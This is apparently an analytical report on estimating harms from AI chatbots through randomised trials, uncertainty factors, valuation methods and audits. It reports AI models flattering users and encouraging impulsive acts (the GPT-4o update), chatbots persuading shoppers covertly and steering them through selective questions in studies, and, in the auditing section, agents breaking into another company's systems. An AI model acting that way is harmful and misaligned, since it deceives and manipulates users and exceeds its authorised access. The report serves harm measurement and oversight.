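An average effect of 0.01 standard deviations could mean that everyone became slightly lonelier, or that one person in 100 became lonelier by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. If a chatbot badly harmed 2% of its users and helped another 2% equally, the average effect would be zero.

To look for vulnerable groups, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery had a stronger effect on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. They found no sign of this, which suggests that ordinary users are affected too. But the trial could have missed a real difference, because comparing the effect in two subgroups takes several times as many people as measuring the overall effect.

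Even a trial with 157,000 people in each group is too small to detect very rare injuries like those in the medicine example. Trials also tend to avoid the most dangerous situations. Cheng and colleagues designed theirs to minimise the risk to participants, and warn that effects outside the laboratory could be much more severe.

Random assignment also has trouble measuring harm to something people share. If an assistant misinforms half the voters and changes the result of an election, the other half live under the same government. Comparing the two groups would reveal the false beliefs but not the damage from the election.

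### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012, Facebook ran the best-known trial large enough to detect an effect of 0.01. For one week, it hid some emotional posts from the feeds of certain users in an experiment on 689,003 people. Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two academics published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words.

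The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, and each group contained about 155,000 people who had written something that week. The paper gives its smallest effect as 0.001. This may be a misprint for 0.01, because a trial of this size could not reliably have detected an effect of 0.001. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even 0.001 mattered at Facebook's scale, where it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

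The researchers were right that a tiny average effect can add up to a large number, but that number was a count of words. Someone who writes fewer cheerful words after reading gloomy posts may feel sad, or may just think a joke would be tactless. Critics pointed out that counting words is a crude way to measure emotion. To turn the result into an amount of harm, the researchers would have had to find out how people felt.

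Most of the anger was about consent, because Facebook had relied on its general terms for it and had not told users about the experiment or let them refuse. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment, because Facebook had run it and the university's researchers had worked only with the results. The journal later published a note of concern that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

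### Trials that only a company can run

An AI company could easily run a trial of the necessary size. Two groups of 157,000 people would be about one in 3,800 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Companies already give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results, a method called *A/B testing*. If a company surveyed people about their lives and only one in ten answered, it would need to invite 3.1 million users, or about 0.3% of the total.

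A large trial is useful only if it measures the right thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In OpenAI's A/B tests before the release, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly wrong, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI also said that the update's training had made more use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the safeguards against flattery.

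OpenAI said the A/B test involved a small number of people, but even 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users at the time would have been 500,000 people. A larger test would have measured approval more precisely, but approval was misleading. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, although the flattery had made them less willing to end a quarrel. Users' ratings of real Claude conversations showed a similar pattern.

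A company that tested a relationship-seeking model for only a day or two would also overestimate how much users would like it a month later. Kirk and colleagues found that people initially rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation.

A better trial would ask people a few weeks later whether they had made up with a friend or what they had paid for a kettle. Shoppers could send a photo of the receipt, which would reveal losses they hadn't noticed. To compare using an assistant with not using one, researchers could pay a randomly chosen group to stop for a month, as others have done with social media.

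### Consent and the risk of causing harm

Telling people about an experiment can change its result. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more suspicious. Without the warning, the measured effect might have been larger, but people would have had no chance to refuse. The warning seems a reasonable compromise, since the consent form did not have to name the topic.

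Researchers can also repair some of the damage afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues explained the purpose of their study to everyone who took part, including people who didn't finish, and let them have their data deleted. Costello and colleagues found that corrections could reverse the false beliefs their chatbots had encouraged. A company that tested slanted shopping advice could refund the $4 more easily than it could restore a friendship that ended because of flattering advice.

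When a flaw already exists, a company can measure its effect by testing the correction, which gives nobody worse advice than before. If every user currently receives slanted recommendations, the company can correct them for a randomly chosen half and compare what the two groups pay. The other half has to wait for the correction, so an independent ethics board should limit the delay, perhaps to two weeks for kettle recommendations. If the flaw produces dangerous medical advice, the company should correct the answers for everyone at once, even though it would then have no comparison group.

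## Putting an estimate together

A trial that compares slanted with neutral advice measures the effect per person. Estimating the total harm also requires figures for exposure, prevalence and the size of the loss, along with an estimate of how wrong each might be. The seven steps below combine existing proposals and are not an established standard method.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a similar sequence for attacks that use AI. The steps are to estimate the risk without AI, ask experts how much AI would add to each factor, and combine their answers by simulation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, also favours splitting the path to harm into steps, partly because this shows where most of the uncertainty comes from. Estimating small losses in private conversations also requires correcting for classifier errors and running an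 experiment on people.

### The seven steps

1. Define the harm and the alternative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* supplies the form of the question, to which the evaluator should add a counterfactual. For example: "How much more did American adults pay for household goods last year because an assistant's advice was slanted, compared with the same assistant without the slant?"

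2. Measure exposure. A company can count its shopping conversations, but its logs leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare relying on such data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. A survey of the whole population fills the gap.

3. Sample conversations, label them and correct the count for the classifier's errors. The classifier should read the whole conversation, because an assistant can steer people through its questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks only about a feature on which the sponsored product does well. Its final recommendation fits the answers, so a check of the recommendation alone could miss the slant. In simulations, a mild commercial instruction had no effect on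 the outcome, but an explicit one did.

4. Take the effect per person from a randomised trial. Logs rarely show what people bought. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 real requests for help with a purchase. The assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them, but no user later reported buying anything or giving up. Tannenbaum works for a company that helps brands appear in AI answers.

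5. Value the loss, in money if possible.

6. Subtract the benefits, using the same alternative as in the first step. If the alternative is the same assistant without the slant, most of its benefits drop out, because the corrected version would provide them too.

7. Report a range and who bears the loss. In a survey of 1,163 Americans that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16% of white adults. The groups were small, but if the gap is real, bad health advice would fall more heavily on Black users.

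### The shopping example with its errors

Suppose an assistant gives shopping advice in 2 billion conversations a year and wrongly steers the shopper in 2% of them. A quarter of those 40 million conversations lead to a more expensive purchase that would not otherwise have happened, and each purchase costs the shopper an extra $4:

2,000,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × $4 = $40 million

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* expresses doubt about an input as an *uncertainty factor*, u. The analyst is 95% confident that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. The errors are *log-normal*, meaning they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The analyst has to choose u by judgement, and the values of u used here are invented.

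| Input | Estimate | Uncertainty factor | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping conversations a year | 2 billion | 1.2 | 1% |
| Share wrongly steered | 2% | 2 | 11% |
| Share of those that change the purchase | 25% | 5 | 60% |
| Loss per changed purchase | $4 | 3 | 28% |

If the four errors are independent, the factor for the total (U) follows from:

(ln U)² = (ln 1.2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 3)² = 0.03 + 0.48 + 2.59 + 1.21 = 4.31

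The square root of 4.31 is 2.08, so U is about 8 and the range runs from $5 million to $320 million. The effect on behaviour accounts for 2.59 of the 4.31, or 60%.

Multiplying the four factors would give 36 and a range from $1.1 million to $1.4 billion, but that assumes all four inputs are badly wrong in the same direction. Real errors may be neither independent nor perfectly aligned. For instance, a loose definition of "wrongly steered" raises the second input and probably lowers the third, so the two errors partly cancel.

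The log-normal assumption also needs correcting, because multiplying 25% by 5 gives 125%, and no more than 100% of conversations can change a purchase. Capping that input at 100% lowers the top of the range to about $280 million. The $40 million is the median, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is higher, at about $66 million, because the largest possible totals pull it up.

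Accounting for benefits adds uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator has measured the $40 million in harm against shopping without an assistant, and the assistant saves other shoppers $15 million, with an uncertainty factor of 3. The best estimate of net harm is $25 million, but the benefits have about a one in five chance of exceeding the harm.

### What a better trial would buy

Knowing exactly how many people asked for advice and how often the assistant steered them would reduce the overall factor only from 8 to 7. A trial that cut the factor for changed purchases from 5 to 2 would reduce the overall factor to 4.4, for a range of $9 million to $176 million. The size of the loss would then be the largest source of doubt. If receipts and price records then cut the factor for the size of the loss from 3 to 1.5, the range would shrink to between $14 million and $117 million.

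A shopping trial shows why the effect on behaviour is so uncertain. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who often read e-books choose one to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored".

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
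| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Persuasion therefore had an effect of 14 to 39 percentage points, depending on the chatbot's instructions and the comparison. The invented 25% falls inside this range, but the effect could be different for kettles. The participants had to choose a book and were not spending their own money, while a kettle buyer can check another shop or keep the old kettle.

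If 45% of people with slanted advice bought the expensive kettle and 20% of people with neutral advice did, about 630 people in each group would be enough to measure the gap to within 5 points. Most of the remaining doubt would be about whether the participants behaved like ordinary shoppers. A larger sample would not settle that, so it would be better to spend the money on real purchases than on more participants.

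Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that random assignment reveals the effect of getting one chatbot rather than another, but not the effect of having one kind of conversation rather than another, because each participant helps to shape the conversation. In their example, a therapist calms down a rude chatbot while an internet troll provokes it, so comparing polite with rude conversations would partly compare therapists with trolls. An evaluator should therefore use the average effect of receiving the slanted assistant, rather than pick out the conversations in which it pushed hardest.

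### Valuing losses that are not money

Economists often value a loss by people's *willingness to pay* to avoid it. Salvi and colleagues ran a small test of this by letting participants swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. When participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group. Many of the people the chatbot steered may therefore have lost very little by choosing a different book. This is plausible because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random.

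Willingness to pay fails to measure the harm from false beliefs because nobody will pay to correct a belief they think is true. With dependence, it can be misleading, since someone who depends on a chatbot might pay a good deal to keep it, and a survey would record that harm as a benefit.

The *value of a statistical life* extends the method to deaths. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* explains that it reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation uses for 2025. This measure would suit medical advice that slightly raises the risk of death, but most false beliefs don't change anyone's risk of dying, and most harm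 from dependence isn't fatal.

Even official values are disputed. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi commented that there was "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach (quoted in Federal Register, 2026). The choice would matter for companion chatbots, which many teenagers use.

Health researchers use *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), which add the years lost to early death to the years lived with an illness, weighted by its severity from 0 to 1. A mild depressive episode has a weight of about 0.15. If a chatbot caused two months of mild depression in 100,000 people, the loss would be 100,000 × 1/6 × 0.15 = 2,500 DALYs. DALYs could capture depression that results from dependence, but not the friendships someone neglected while still in good health or a false belief about how votes are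 counted.

A severity scale can cover almost any kind of harm. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates real answers from 1 to 7 on how likely they are to cause harm, and separately on how severe the harm would be. On the severity scale, 2 means brief discomfort or similar, and 7 means death or permanent damage. These numbers are ranks, so adding them makes no sense. Seven cases of brief discomfort would total 14, the same as two deaths. A rater who sees only one answer also can't judge dependence, which develops over months.

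Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, suggest ranking harms to fundamental rights by severity because money is a poor unit for measuring harm to democracy or free expression. They note that courts sometimes award money for violations of a right. An EU court awarded one man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data. Applying that amount to 10 million users would give €4 billion, but this total would depend far more on one court judgment than on anything a researcher measured.

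An evaluator should report each kind of harm in its own unit when the total would depend more on the prices assigned to the harms than on the measurements, or when the harm falls on something people share. For example, the report could list $40 million in overpayments, 2,500 DALYs and 3 million people with a false belief about vote counting on separate lines.

Officials may then treat the unpriced lines as zero. In 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, because it thought the old figures gave "a false sense of precision". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that regulatory analyses have always involved uncertainty. A spokesperson told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that the change did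 not mean ignoring people's health, but the Salata Institute expects the agency to disregard the benefits altogether.

A break-even price avoids both mistakes. If correcting the 3 million false beliefs would cost $2 million, the work is worthwhile as long as each correction is worth at least 67 cents. Officials can judge whether a correction is worth at least that much without claiming to know its exact value.

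### Counting each loss once

If shoppers in the example have two conversations about each purchase and the assistant gives the same slanted advice both times, the total falls from $40 million to $20 million. The self-harm estimate in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* has a similar weakness, because a conversation that lasts more than a week may count several times.

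The same loss can also appear under two headings. One answer might both flatter a shopper and recommend a kettle overpriced by $4, so adding "harm from flattery" to "harm from slanted advice" would count the $4 twice. Adding lost wages to the value of a statistical life also counts a loss twice, because what people will pay to reduce their risk of death already reflects the income they would lose.

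Confusing people with conversations is another easy mistake. Tannenbaum cites a survey in which 57.5% of people who use AI at least occasionally had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. That is the share who had ever done so, and it says little about a single conversation. If each conversation has a probability q of containing slanted advice, the chance of meeting it at least once in m independent conversations is:

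1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 2% and 28 shopping conversations a year, roughly Profound's average for ChatGPT users, the chance of being misled at least once is 43%. A critic could correctly report that the assistant misleads 43% of shoppers in a year, and the company could correctly report that 98% of its advice is sound.

Some harms grow faster than exposure. Suppose 90 out of 100 people spend one hour a week with a companion chatbot and the other ten spend 11 hours, so the average is two hours. If the harm grows with the square of the time, the group suffers 1,300 units of harm (90 × 1 + 10 × 121). An evaluator who assumed everyone spent two hours would calculate only 400 (100 × 4). Parikh and colleagues add that moderate use might help people while extreme use harms them, in which case an estimate based on average use could even have the wrong sign. Evaluators should estimate the effect separately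 for light and heavy users, preferably by limiting use for a randomly chosen group.

Harm can also spread to people who never used the assistant. If the maker of the expensive kettle raises its price because AI assistants keep sending it customers, everyone who buys that kettle pays more. A trial would miss this loss because both groups face the higher price.

### Who could do each step

No single organisation has both the data and the independence to do everything.

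| Task | Who could do it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm and the alternative | Regulator | Companies and consumer groups |
| Measure exposure | Company | Academic survey panel |
| Sample and label conversations | Independent auditor with access to logs | Panel of users who share their chats |
| Measure the effect per person | Academic researchers | Company, by repeating the trial on its own users |
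| Value the loss | Regulator | Outside economists |
| Measure the benefits | Company | Academic researchers |
| Report the range and who bears the loss | Regulator | Anyone, if the inputs are public |

Outside auditors are in the weakest position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists logs among the resources they may need, but finds that access is still at the developer's discretion. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

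Goyal and colleagues also tested what auditors need for different tasks. When auditors measured how differently a model treated two groups of people, more data and computing power helped them more than access to the model's inner workings. Counting slanted recommendations is a similar task, so an auditor might manage without the model's weights, which companies are reluctant to share. But the test used small artificial models, and its results may not carry over to chatbots.

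Auditors and companies would also need shared definitions. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop where researchers, companies, policymakers and public health experts discussed how to define chatbot harms, measure them in real use and reduce them. It recommends clearer categories of harm, more standardised measurement, and closer coordination between industry, academia and regulators. Participants also wanted to separate harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that cause them and from the user's social and developmental circumstances. In the shopping example, the $4 is an outcome and the slanted advice is a mechanism, and an evaluator who confuses them will report 40 million harmed shoppers instead of 10 million. The recommendations are sensible but general, and they don't supply the definitions.

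### Privacy, gaming and cost

Users may object that an audit lets strangers read their conversations. A system like Clio does most of the work without anyone reading them, but people still have to check some of the labels. They could do this on chats from volunteers, but that would make the correction for classifier errors less reliable.

Companies could also manipulate the result, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For example, a company could collect very little data, observe no harm and report a risk of zero. A regulator can remove this incentive by using the top of the estimated range. If an auditor finds no slanted answers in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Finding none in 10,000 lowers that limit to 0.03%, so honest companies would benefit from larger samples.

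Faked evidence is harder to deal with. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell that a developer had substituted one response for another, and found that access to the model's inner workings mattered most. As an easier safeguard, the auditor can draw the sample and compare it with chats that users have shared independently.

The cost is modest for a harm this common. Checking about 4,700 random conversations would measure a rate of 2% to within 0.4 percentage points. At ten minutes each and $50 an hour, that would cost about $39,000. Rare harms cost much more to count. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* warns that frequent model updates quickly make safety findings outdated. An evaluator could recount slanted answers after every major update and repeat the more expensive trial less often, since shoppers probably change more slowly than the software.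 A new model might be more persuasive, though, so the old trial's results would not hold indefinitely.

### How much precision a decision needs

A regulator that only wants to rank problems can accept a wide range. If each estimate has an uncertainty factor of 8, a $40 million harm is clearly smaller than a $4 billion one, because their ranges don't overlap. Ranking the $40 million harm against a $100 million one is much harder, because the $100 million harm has only about a 73% chance of being larger.

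To decide whether to order a fix, a regulator has to compare its cost with the harm. If removing the slant costs $2 million, even the bottom of the range, $5 million, justifies it, and a better trial would only delay the decision. If the fix costs $50 million a year, the average of $66 million justifies it but the median of $40 million does not. A regulator that makes many such decisions and wants the least total harm should use the average. A better trial would be worth paying for in this case because it could change the decision.

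A penalty based on harm needs the most precise estimate. With a range of $5 million to $280 million, the company's expert and the government's expert could defend figures more than 50 times apart. A better trial and a study of receipts would narrow the range to $14 million to $117 million and lower the average to about $47 million. A court might still choose the bottom of that range, because a company can more easily accept a sum that the harm almost certainly exceeded. The company would then pay too little if the true total is near $47 million, and the shortfall would be much larger if regulators catch only a few of the assistants that slant their advice.
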